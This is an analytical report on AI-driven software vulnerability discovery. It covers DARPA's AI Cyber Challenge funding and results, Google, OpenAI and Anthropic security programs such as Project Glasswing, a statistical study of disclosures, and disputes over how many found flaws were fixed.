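The $29.5 million was public money, with $7 million for the small firms, $14 million for the seven finalists and $8.5 million for the top three in the final. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, the agency committed $20 million to the prizes and to helping teams put their technology into use. In August 2025 the two agencies added $1.4 million for finalists that applied their systems to important real-world software, and they eventually paid out $830,000 of it.

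DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for the final, or $50,000 for each of the seven teams. The three companies together gave $1.05 million, though some press reports said each had given more than $1 million.

Before the semifinal, these companies and Microsoft had also provided credits of $5,000 per team. DARPA's wording does not make clear whether that amount came from each company or from all four combined. For 42 teams, the total would be $210,000 if the amount was combined and $840,000 if it was per company.

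| Contribution | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for small firms | $7 million | |
| Prizes for the seven finalists | $14 million | |
| Prizes in the final | $8.5 million | |
| Later prizes, as paid out | $0.83 million | |
| Credits for the semifinal | | $0.21–0.84 million |
| Credits for the final | | $1.05 million |
| Total | $30.33 million | $1.26–1.89 million |

The companies therefore supplied about 4% to 6% of the prizes and credits combined. Each finalist also had $85,000 of computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in the scored round. DARPA does not list this among Microsoft's gifts for the final, but even if Microsoft donated all of it, the private share would stay below 8%. Counting the government's costs for running the contest would lower the share further.

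Counting staff time would raise the value of the companies' support. Microsoft and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, advised the organisers and the teams. Google (2024) described how its engineers helped design the challenges and built a trial system to test the contest.

Google's most useful contribution may have been OSS-Fuzz, a project it had built years earlier. OSS-Fuzz tests more than 1,000 open-source programs and keeps the tools needed to build each of them. The organisers had to do a great deal of engineering for every program they included in the semifinal. They based all the challenges in the final on OSS-Fuzz, which saved much of that work. Google would have run the service without the contest, so its additionality is low, but replacing it would have been expensive.

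In the scored round, the teams used far less than the $1.05 million in credits that the companies announced. Zhang and colleagues report that each team could spend $50,000 on models in that round, and that five of the seven used less than a quarter of this. Together the teams used about $79,000, of which roughly $55,000 went to Anthropic's models, $20,000 to OpenAI's and less than $5,000 to Google's. These figures exclude credits used for development and three practice rounds, but the teams' total use may still have been well below the announced amount.

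### What the systems found

In the final, the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA had first announced a total of 70 flaws but later corrected it. In the semifinal, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%. A rule change may explain part of the improvement in patching. In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw that it had itself proved, while the final also rewarded good patches from systems that were poor at finding flaws.

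The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, with 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives 27, all of which the security firm Ada Logics reproduced before reporting any to maintainers. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which managed the disclosures. Fewer than 27 were new security problems, because maintainers had already fixed some of the flaws by the time Ada Logics checked them, and others did not matter for security. For example, users of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, are told to expect errors when it processes a file, so an input that causes one is not a vulnerability.

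DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task" and compared this with bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because a task is not a flaw found and fixed. According to Zhang and colleagues' figures, the seven teams spent about $355,000 on models and cloud computing in the scored round. That is about $4,900 for each of the 72 planted and real flaws that DARPA counted. A single system would have cost less per flaw, since all seven teams were searching for the same ones. Neither figure includes the years of salaries behind the systems or the work of checking the results.

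### What decided the ranking

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, won with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, scored 219.4, and the security company Theori scored 210.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of Team Atlanta's lead to reliability. The Trail of Bits system stopped working after the third of the scored round's seven phases and Theori's after the fourth, while Team Atlanta's kept earning points. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but it lost 16.3 for inaccurate submissions and finished third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

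The researchers also tried simpler tools on the same 63 flaws under easier conditions. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of them. The researchers then gave proofs of the flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running on a model from early 2025. It correctly patched 33 flaws for about $120 in total model use. The researchers concluded that a system that reliably applied only these basic methods would have finished in the top three. A high score therefore reflected good engineering at least as much as advanced AI.

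The contest systems found 22 flaws that ordinary fuzzing had missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit most of that gain to language models. To reach some of these flaws, an input has to be a valid PDF or spreadsheet with one harmful detail inside. Fuzzing's random changes almost never produce such a file, but a model can read the code and work out what input the program requires.

Several of the researchers had a stake in these conclusions. The co-authors include Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta and employees of Kudu Dynamics, a contractor that helped run the contest. Their involvement gave the study access to the full database of results, and the finding that basic tools could find half of the flaws is unflattering to them.

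Their most worrying result is that human reviewers found 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches to be wrong, though all 53 had passed every automatic check. One stopped an image library from crashing but changed the colours at the edges of pictures. Others put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop without fixing its cause. The contest systems mostly did better, though the accuracy of their patches ranged from 23% to 100%. Since the contest also scored patches by automatic tests, its total of 43 may include some that a maintainer would reject.

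### The tools after the contest

All seven teams published their systems, four of them on the day of the results. Seven months later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) described the systems as "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had designed them for the contest's cloud set-up, which the organisers shut down after the final. Atlanta's system needed more than 20 cloud machines and could not examine a new program without them.

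This verdict is a little harsh. Chin and colleagues, some of whom also belonged to Team Atlanta, were presenting a replacement, and their own survey found that three teams had released versions that run on an ordinary machine and a fourth had published instructions for doing so. But the replacement, a free framework also called OSS-CRS, does solve a real problem. It runs such systems on a single computer and stops them when they reach a spending limit. The researchers needed about eight working days to move the main bug-finding parts of Atlanta's system to it. They then ran the system on eight open-source projects, for up to 24 hours each and with at most $50 of model use per run, and found ten previously unknown flaws. By the time they wrote the paper, maintainers had fixed three, confirmed one and not yet answered about the other six.

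Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, by the time the extra prizes ended in March 2026. The agencies paid $10,000 per flaw on average. Woeste reports that FuzzingBrain, a system from one of the lower-placed finalists, has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and that maintainers have fixed 36 of those flaws. Team Atlanta has used OSS-CRS to find 25, nine of which have been fixed. These totals may overlap, but they show that the contest led to repairs in software people use.

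The main users in 2026 are still the teams that built the tools. Axios reported that DARPA had held regular meetings with more than 40 government agencies about using them, but operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to respond. Theori sells a commercial version of its system, Xint, and told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with "fewer than five" such operators. Some operators did not understand how the tool would work on their equipment, others thought their own staff were enough, and others could not get permission.

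Trail of Bits has had more success in a project with the US health department that has fixed many flaws in medical devices. The company had to build an entirely new system for this work instead of using the tool it had published, because the software in these devices usually comes as machine code rather than the readable source code used in the contest. The contest did give the company experience and contacts.

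Operators can benefit without using the tools themselves, since their equipment often contains open-source components, provided that the fixes reach it.

Nobody has clearly committed to paying for long-term upkeep. OpenSSF now hosts OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain. In *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, Diecks (2026) offered the project a neutral home and people to check its reports before they reach busy maintainers, but mentioned no maintenance budget. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Microsoft do much of the development. Theori can pay for its own system from sales. Anyone who runs one of the tools has to pay for the models.

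### Cost compared with company models

Former contestants say their tools do much the same work as the AI companies' own products for far less money. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might unknowingly spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching its code with Claude and get reports of little value. The contestants were also unimpressed by Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses to find software flaws for selected organisations. Theori's Tyler Nighswander said such capabilities had been familiar in his field for a while.

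These are competitors' opinions, and none of the competitors cited a test of both kinds of tool on the same code. The $50 runs by Chin and colleagues show that real flaws can be found on a small budget, but not how many a stronger model would have found in the same programs.

The free tools use company models, so the contrast between the two is also partly false. The published settings for one part of Atlanta's system specify models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OSS-CRS can connect to a model that users run on their own machines, but the contest did little to encourage this. Two teams adapted open models, and only one used its model in the final. The savings come mostly from using cheaper models, leaving part of the work to fuzzing, and setting a firm spending limit.

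### How much the donations mattered

The case for the companies is that a modest gift helped produce a large public benefit. University teams could try several companies' models without worrying about the bill, and those models found flaws that older methods had missed. The resulting systems are free for anyone to use, and maintainers have since fixed dozens of real flaws that the systems found.

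But the teams could have managed without the donated credits. Each finalist had already won $2 million from the government, and the largest bill for model use in the scored round was $29,400, less than 1.5% of that sum. DARPA could have bought all the donated credits for the final by adding less than 4% to its prizes. The prizes paid for the engineering that decided the ranking, and the government's conditions ensured that the systems became public. The companies also had a commercial reason to take part, since every team that built its system around their models, and everyone who later used those systems, became a possible customer.

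The companies' knowledge, especially Google's experience with OSS-Fuzz, would have been harder to replace than their credits. Their models were also essential, but the companies had built them to sell, and DARPA could have bought access. On this evidence, the program depended mainly on the state, and the companies made it somewhat cheaper and easier to run. Citing the contest as a reason to leave AI developers without rules therefore means relying mainly on taxpayers, not developers, to fund the defences.

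## Company programs that use AI to find software flaws

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all run programs that use AI to find vulnerabilities, either by searching other people's software or by giving organisations a model to search their own. These programs are harder to judge than DARPA's contest. DARPA planted flaws for the contest, so it knew how many the teams had missed. Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, and most of the reported results come from the companies themselves.

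### How a program finds a flaw

In these programs, an AI model searches code chosen from the company's own products, its customers' software, or open-source projects that many others depend on. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes how a tool the company announced in October 2025 does this. Aardvark reads the whole project and writes a threat model, a summary of what the software has to protect and where an attack might come from. It checks the existing code against that summary, then checks each new change the same way.

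When Aardvark finds a possible flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a crash does no harm. This removes many false alarms, but people still have to check whether the project already documents the behaviour, whether someone else has reported it, and how serious the flaw is. Severity depends mainly on how much damage the flaw allows and how easily an attacker could reach it.

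The finder then sends a private report to the maintainers or the software's supplier, often with a proposed fix. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, the details normally become public 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. A company that scans its own product can skip the report because its engineers can change the code themselves.

### Google's Big Sleep and CodeMender

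Google's security researchers and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google runs itself. In November 2024, they announced that it had found a flaw in the database engine SQLite. ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* quotes them as saying they believe this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. Such a flaw lets a program read or write memory it should not access.

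According to iTnews' *Google's Big Sleep security AI agent foils bug exploitation*, Google said that attackers were about to use a second SQLite flaw, previously known only to them, when SQLite's developers fixed it in 2025. If Google's account is right, the program prevented an attack, which is much stronger evidence of protection than a count of flaws.

Google's CodeMender concentrates on fixing flaws. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its fixes in six months. CodeMender traces a flaw to its cause, writes a patch and tests whether the patch breaks anything. A second model compares the old code with the new. Human researchers reviewed every patch before Google submitted it, which is valuable because automatic checks miss some bad patches, as the study of DARPA's contest found. CodeMender can also rewrite code to rule out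 a whole class of flaws. Google tried this on parts of libwebp, an image library with a flaw that attackers had once used to break into iPhones.

In July 2026 Google began offering CodeMender to its cloud customers. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, wrote that only a few governments and trusted partners would get a version with a specialised cybersecurity model. They quoted praise from Salesforce and Robinhood but did not say how many flaws CodeMender had found or fixed.

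Mandiant, Google's security firm, has a separate tool that produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months but only 12 CVEs, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. False alarms and duplicates explain part of the gap. Flaws in a company's private code also don't normally get CVEs, so the public CVE catalogue misses some real repairs.

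### OpenAI's Aardvark, Daybreak and Patch the Planet

OpenAI first offered Aardvark to invited partners. OpenAI reported that the tool found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects, and that its work on open-source software had led to ten CVEs. In March 2026, the company renamed it Codex Security and opened it to paying ChatGPT customers, with the first month free. Some open-source maintainers got it for free.

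OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings from 1.2 million code changes in 30 days. OpenAI said the false-alarm rate had fallen by more than half but did not give the starting rate, so readers cannot work out how many of the 11,353 findings were real. Use of the tool then grew quickly, to more than 30 million code changes in over 30,000 projects, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation*.

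Codex Security is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cybersecurity program, along with specialised models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. Defenders who pass OpenAI's checks can use more capable tools with fewer restrictions, under closer oversight. Security companies can build the models into their own products. When OpenAI expanded the program on 22 June 2026, it said its models were finding flaws faster than defenders could fix them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists $17 million in credits and direct support for open-source security, separate from a pledge of $1 billion in subsidised access, mostly for essential services.

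Patch the Planet, which OpenAI launched the same day, tries to address the shortage of repairs. Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's contest, supplies engineers who each spend a week on one open-source project. They first ask the maintainers where they most need help. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that the engineers check every security finding by hand before passing it on, because the models still produce many false alarms. The engineers also write patches, and the maintainers decide which to accept.

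Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects after the first week. By early November, Trail of Bits listed 72 projects, 2,055 issues and 679 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 472. About 23% of the issues therefore had an accepted fix. One maintainer wrote that the team found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, in code that countless people had already checked with AI. The accepted patches are better evidence than such comments, because Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish and maintainers were free to reject the patches.

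OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.5 found a flaw in the Firefox browser during OpenAI's own safety tests. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed the flaw two days before a hacking contest in Berlin, and five of the six teams that had planned to attack Firefox withdrew. Several skilled teams had probably been relying on the same flaw. Criminals might have found it too, so the fix very likely removed a real danger.

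### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations, which could use the model to secure their own software and open-source code.

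Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in credits, plus $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. After using the credits, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. How much of the $100 million has been used is unknown, because Anthropic did not report it in the launch announcement or in its May and June updates.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged the model's false-alarm rate to be better than human testers'. While testing Mythos, Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier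 version with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the first group included few organisations from the power, water, health care, communications and hardware sectors. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

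By October Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified flaws for April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The October figure covered all verified flaws and the May figure only serious ones, so the 13-fold difference between them does not measure growth. Partners and others had so far rated more than 33,000 of the flaws as serious, including some from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. These totals, which do not count repairs, came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate is too high if the partners with the most to report were also the most likely to answer.

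That month Anthropic also set up three levels of access for vetted security teams. The first covers defensive work, the second adds authorised attack tests, and the third, open only to a limited group, has the fewest safeguards. Glasswing members moved to the third level.

Outsiders can check very little of this. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that outsiders can measure only Anthropic's open-source findings, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may fix their own products quietly. Even the open-source results are disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticises how few of those flaws Anthropic has marked as fixed. The limits on what partners could share had already caused a political argument in May. Quartz (2026) reported Representative Josh Gottheimer's view that "no entity should be contractually restricted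 from warning others" about urgent cyber risks.

### What the Glasswing firms disclosed

When companies publish flaws, researchers can compare the records across firms. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used these records to estimate what access to Mythos added. The data cover the 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws in Chinese products that appear only in China's national database. Mosk assigned each flaw to the firms whose products contained it.

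The main analysis runs from six months before the launch to six months after it. It compares 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners, Anthropic and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of the 267 could join. Mosk used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another:

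log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect removes changes that affected all firms alike. β measures the extra growth in disclosures at the firms with access. Mosk's main estimate of β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 more a month for a firm that had averaged 29.

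The size of the effect depends on the comparison, as these estimates from the study show.

| Comparison | β | Relative change in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | 0.784 | +119% |
| Same firms, allowing for a longer-term trend at Glasswing firms | 0.687 | +99% |
| Same firms, separating out the rise since February 2026 | 0.486 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 0.339 | +40% |
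| Chinese firms, with an imaginary launch in April 2025 | −0.034 | −3% |

The last row is a check on the method. Nothing happened in April 2025, and Mosk found no effect. The third row matters because some of the increase may have come from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February and which Chinese firms also could not use. But the launch partners began using Mythos in March, so this row probably credits some of Mythos's effect to Opus.

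Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times relative to Chinese firms. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker can use remotely without an account roughly doubled, as did those of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check. The firms were not just publishing old reports, since the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited over three months did not change.

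It is less clear that Mythos found these flaws. The average Glasswing firm credited its own staff with about 4 flaws a month before access and 32 after, which is the most direct evidence that the model helped. But flaws found by outsiders rose by more, from about 18 to 54 a month. Most of that increase came from individuals with no stated employer, and independent researchers had no access to Mythos. Many of these individuals had not been active in 2024, and public AI models may have made it easier for them to start. About a quarter of the flaws have no named finder, so the firms' own share could be larger than the credits suggest.

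### Whether Chinese firms are a fair comparison

The Chinese firms are a good comparison group mainly because Anthropic excluded them for reasons unrelated to their software. They also make similar products, including phones, routers and operating systems, and 94% of their recent flaws appear in the same international catalogue. Before the launch, disclosures in the two groups showed no clear difference in trend.

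However, the firms differ greatly in size. The 27 best-known Chinese firms each disclosed about five flaws a month, compared with 29 for a Glasswing firm. Five companies account for about two-thirds of the Chinese total. When Mosk used only those 27 firms, the estimated increase fell to about 90%.

Chinese law is another difference between the groups. Since 2021, suppliers have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and nobody may share the details with most organisations abroad. If the authorities had tightened these rules in April 2026, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and Glasswing would have looked more effective than it was. Mosk found no sign of tightening. Chinese disclosures rose from 157 a month to 193, and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. However, VulDB, a private database that issues many of the CVE numbers for Chinese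 products, went from issuing 172 in April to only 18 in July, before recovering in August. This drop would have exaggerated the difference between the groups for a few months.

A bigger problem is that Chinese firms could not use the leading models of other American developers either. Glasswing firms could use OpenAI's tools, and Google had Big Sleep and CodeMender. Chinese firms had domestic models, but a leading one scored 21 on a test of building working attacks in a controlled setting, compared with 57 for Mythos and about 40 for the best public American models. Mosk's main estimate therefore probably includes some of the benefit of having American AI in general.

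Comparing against the 26 large non-Chinese firms avoids that problem, since they could use the same public models. But Mosk had to end this comparison in May, before the expansion, and the effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later. Some of the 26 may have had Mythos from the start, among the 40 or more organisations that Anthropic did not name, which would make the program look less effective than it was.

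Oracle is hard to classify. It was not a launch partner, yet its disclosures rose from about 28 a month before the launch to 67 in April and May, and then to more than 700 a month over the summer. Anthropic said in its May update that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. If Oracle had Mythos, it does not belong in the comparison group, but if it did not, a large company could achieve a similar surge without Glasswing.

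The nine Russian firms in the analysis add almost nothing to the evidence. They disclosed ten flaws in total during the year, because few Russian suppliers use the international catalogue. Overall, the comparisons make it likely that access to Mythos increased disclosures, but by less than the headline figure.

### Repairs, outside researchers and attacks

A surge in newly found flaws could have overwhelmed the people who fix them. Mosk tested this using 658 flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' discoveries to suppliers and records the dates. Glasswing firms' fixes did not slow down relative to other suppliers', and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The groups that package Linux software for users also kept up, taking a median of one day to ship a fix.

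But the initiative publishes a flaw only once the supplier has fixed it, so the data omit flaws that are still unfixed. By Mosk's counts, the 13 firms disclosed about 9,000 flaws of every origin between April and September, while Anthropic reported 129,000 verified flaws by July. Anthropic's figure covers many more organisations, and plenty of flaws never need a CVE, but there may still be a large backlog missing from the study's data.

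Mosk also tracked 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for a flaw in 2024. Many earn bug bounties, so a supplier's AI competes with them. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than one with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese code. These researchers were as likely as before to report something in a given month, and they seem to have moved to software that Mythos had not searched. This may have spread some of the benefit to firms without access.

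The shift is small for each person, with researchers who had concentrated on Glasswing firms reporting about one fewer flaw in those firms' products every two years. Their reports had begun to fall before the launch, so the program may not explain the whole decline. Because of the newcomers, Glasswing firms still received about three times as many outside reports as before.

The most important question is whether attackers did less damage. Before the launch, attackers used about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, this share fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms. But Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms. The share can fall without attackers using fewer flaws if firms disclose more of them. For example, if firms disclose 500 flaws a month and attackers use seven, the share is 1.4%.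 If the firms then disclose 1,500 and attackers still use seven, the share falls below 0.5%.

Mosk recognises this and treats the lower share as dilution. The result is still somewhat reassuring, because publishing so many more flaws could have helped attackers and there is no evidence that it did. However, Glasswing firms disclose only about four flaws a month that attackers are already using, so the data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. A benefit may also take longer to appear, since attackers probably prepared many of the mid-2026 attacks before April.

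The study follows each flaw only until the supplier releases a fix, so it cannot show whether anyone installed the fix. It also misses flaws in software that companies write for their own use. JPMorganChase disclosed no flaws during the period, so any it fixed in its banking systems do not appear in the study.

### How much would have happened anyway

Most Glasswing partners were fixing products they sell or systems they run. Microsoft, Apple and Google already had large security teams and could easily have paid for the work, so the credits probably led them to do little that they would not have done anyway. Early access to Mythos added more, because they could not get a model that strong anywhere else. The credits may have made a real difference to smaller members.

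The developers benefit too. Glasswing partners learned to use a model that Anthropic would later charge them for, and Anthropic then offered the tools it had built with them to other customers' security teams. It also launched Claude Security, which business customers used with a publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in three weeks. OpenAI and Google turned their research tools into products as well, so ordinary sales now pay for some of this protection. Anthropic gave up revenue by keeping Mythos off the open market, but this was a restriction on its own model rather than a form of resilience.

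Anthropic replies that fixing widely used products protects everyone, because other organisations depend on the partners' code and each repair reduces the risk for billions of people. For example, a small clinic that runs Windows benefits from Microsoft's repairs even if its staff have never heard of Glasswing. For most of the organisations that joined in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good reason to start with the largest suppliers.

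Until the clinic installs the update, though, the published fix may help attackers find the flaw. The fix does not protect a water utility whose equipment is too old to update. Anthropic advised organisations to install fixes faster and to use basic defences that still help when a fix arrives late, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

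## Getting the flaws fixed in open-source software

Anyone who finds a flaw in open-source software has to convince a maintainer to fix it. The maintainer is often a volunteer and may have received dozens of other reports that week. According to figures Anthropic publishes, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws it reported to these projects by November 2026.

### From a report to an installed fix

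The maintainers of curl describe this work in unusual detail. curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet. Billions of people use it every day, mostly without knowing, because other software contains it. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, explains how the project, which he leads, handles a report:

1. Someone sends a private report. A member of the security team, which had seven experienced maintainers in 2025, usually answers within an hour.
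2. The team checks whether the flaw is real. This triage takes from a few hours to several days and usually involves several people. Most reports turn out not to describe a security problem.
3. If the flaw is real, the team and the reporter agree on its severity and write a first patch, which also tests whether they have understood the flaw.
4. The team releases the patch and publishes a CVE, usually along with a new version of curl.
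5. Users install the new version. If they have curl inside another product, they first have to wait for that product's supplier to release an update.

A single release can take a lot of work. The October 2026 release of curl fixed 24 vulnerabilities with CVEs. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Daniel's week October 16, 2026* that he then prepared fixed versions of three older releases, which took 55 patches. The team had six weeks for the cycle instead of the usual eight.

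The triage workload has grown even faster. In 2025 curl received three or four reports a week. Over one weekend in October 2026 and the days after it, about ten arrived each day (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week October 24, 2026*). That is roughly 20 times the 2025 rate, and Stenberg spent most of the week sorting through the reports.

### Anthropic's figures for May 2026

By May 2026, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic gave a figure for each stage of the process. "Serious" here means high or critical severity.

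| Stage | Number | Part of |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws of any severity | 23,019 | |
| Candidates the model rated serious | 6,202 | the 23,019 |
| Serious candidates that people checked | 1,752 | the 6,202 |
| Real flaws among those | 1,587 | the 1,752 |
| Real flaws that the checkers also rated serious | 1,094 | the 1,587 |
| Serious flaws disclosed to maintainers | about 530 | only partly the 1,094 |
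| Serious flaws patched | 75 | the 530 |

The 530 disclosed flaws include some that Anthropic had not checked, because some maintainers had asked it to send its findings without checking them first. It had sent 1,129 findings this way, 175 of which the model rated serious. If the 530 includes all 175, then about 355 serious flaws had reached maintainers after a human check. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 530 that Anthropic had reported about half of its 1,094 confirmed serious flaws.

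Maintainers had fixed 75 flaws, or 14% of the serious ones they knew about. Dividing 75 by all 23,019 candidates gives 0.3%, but that figure is misleading because nobody had checked most of the candidates or told maintainers about them. Much of the work was still waiting on Anthropic, which, with the security firms it hired, had checked 28% of the 6,202 candidates that the model rated serious. If the unchecked ones proved real and serious at the same rate as the checked ones, the total would be about 3,900.

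Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those fixes and probably misses some. Many maintainers were also overloaded. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws that already have a patch, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

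Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws of every severity in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them. Coopersmith (2026) recorded these totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, posted to a security mailing list the day after Anthropic published them. Around 70% of the reports maintainers had received by then were unchecked.

### The dispute over the November count

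Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in early September. VulnCheck said in November that the result looked like "a staggering failure".

The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, a list of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. The hash hides the details from attackers and lets outsiders confirm later that Anthropic has not changed them. Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends.

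The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, fewer than a fifth of all findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's breakdown of the entries: 217 fixed flaws, 4,866 others that maintainers knew about, 193 that Anthropic had yet to report, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries.

Anthropic also publishes a dashboard of totals, which shows almost three times as many fixes. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects, of which maintainers had patched 629. KIberblick compared the two records and found that the 217 flaws were the subset of the 629 marked "fixed" in the ledger.

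Garrity had noticed this mismatch in September. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard, and Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger without reviewing it properly. His November verdict still relied on the ledger's lower figure. By the dashboard's count, maintainers had patched another 208 flaws since September, so fixes had not stalled.

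Disclosure delays may explain part of the gap. If Anthropic changes an entry's status only when it publishes the details, about 45 days after a fix, recent fixes would be missing from the ledger. But maintainers had been patching about 23 of the flaws a week, so a 45-day delay would account for only about 150 of the gap of 412.

The count of 629 could be too low because of the unannounced fixes. It could also overstate what Anthropic achieved, because the company counts any patch that arrives after its report, even if the maintainer never replied. Some maintainers may have been acting on another researcher's report of the same flaw.

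VulnCheck's own tracking also suggests that 217 is too low. Garrity searched CVE records, project advisories and changes to the Linux kernel and found 442 CVEs that he could attribute to Anthropic. Attackers had used two of these flaws. He took this as a sign that the findings matter little to attackers, but attackers would also have used few of the flaws if suppliers and users had fixed them in time.

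VulnCheck has a commercial reason to question a rival source of vulnerability information, and KIberblick noted that VulnCheck's post ended with an advertisement for its products. KIberblick itself runs a small AI service for finding flaws. Anthropic compiles the ledger and the dashboard, and it sells the model that found the flaws. The figures are still useful because outsiders can compare the records and see where they differ.

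VulnCheck's criticism of Anthropic's accuracy rate is partly justified. The dashboard's "true positive rate" of 94.2% covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms have reviewed, about 17% of the total. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a finding counts as a true positive even if somebody had already reported the flaw or the maintainer will not fix it. The rate therefore measures how often Claude describes something real, and many of those reports may be of no use to a maintainer. Claude also exaggerates severity. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude called 91.5% serious, while maintainers called 51.3% serious.

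Another problem was that some maintainers apparently received reports of the same flaw from Anthropic more than once. In October the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. In its November update, it lowered that figure to 3,225. It explained that many of its reports had duplicated its own other findings, and that it had stopped counting these and some withdrawn ones.

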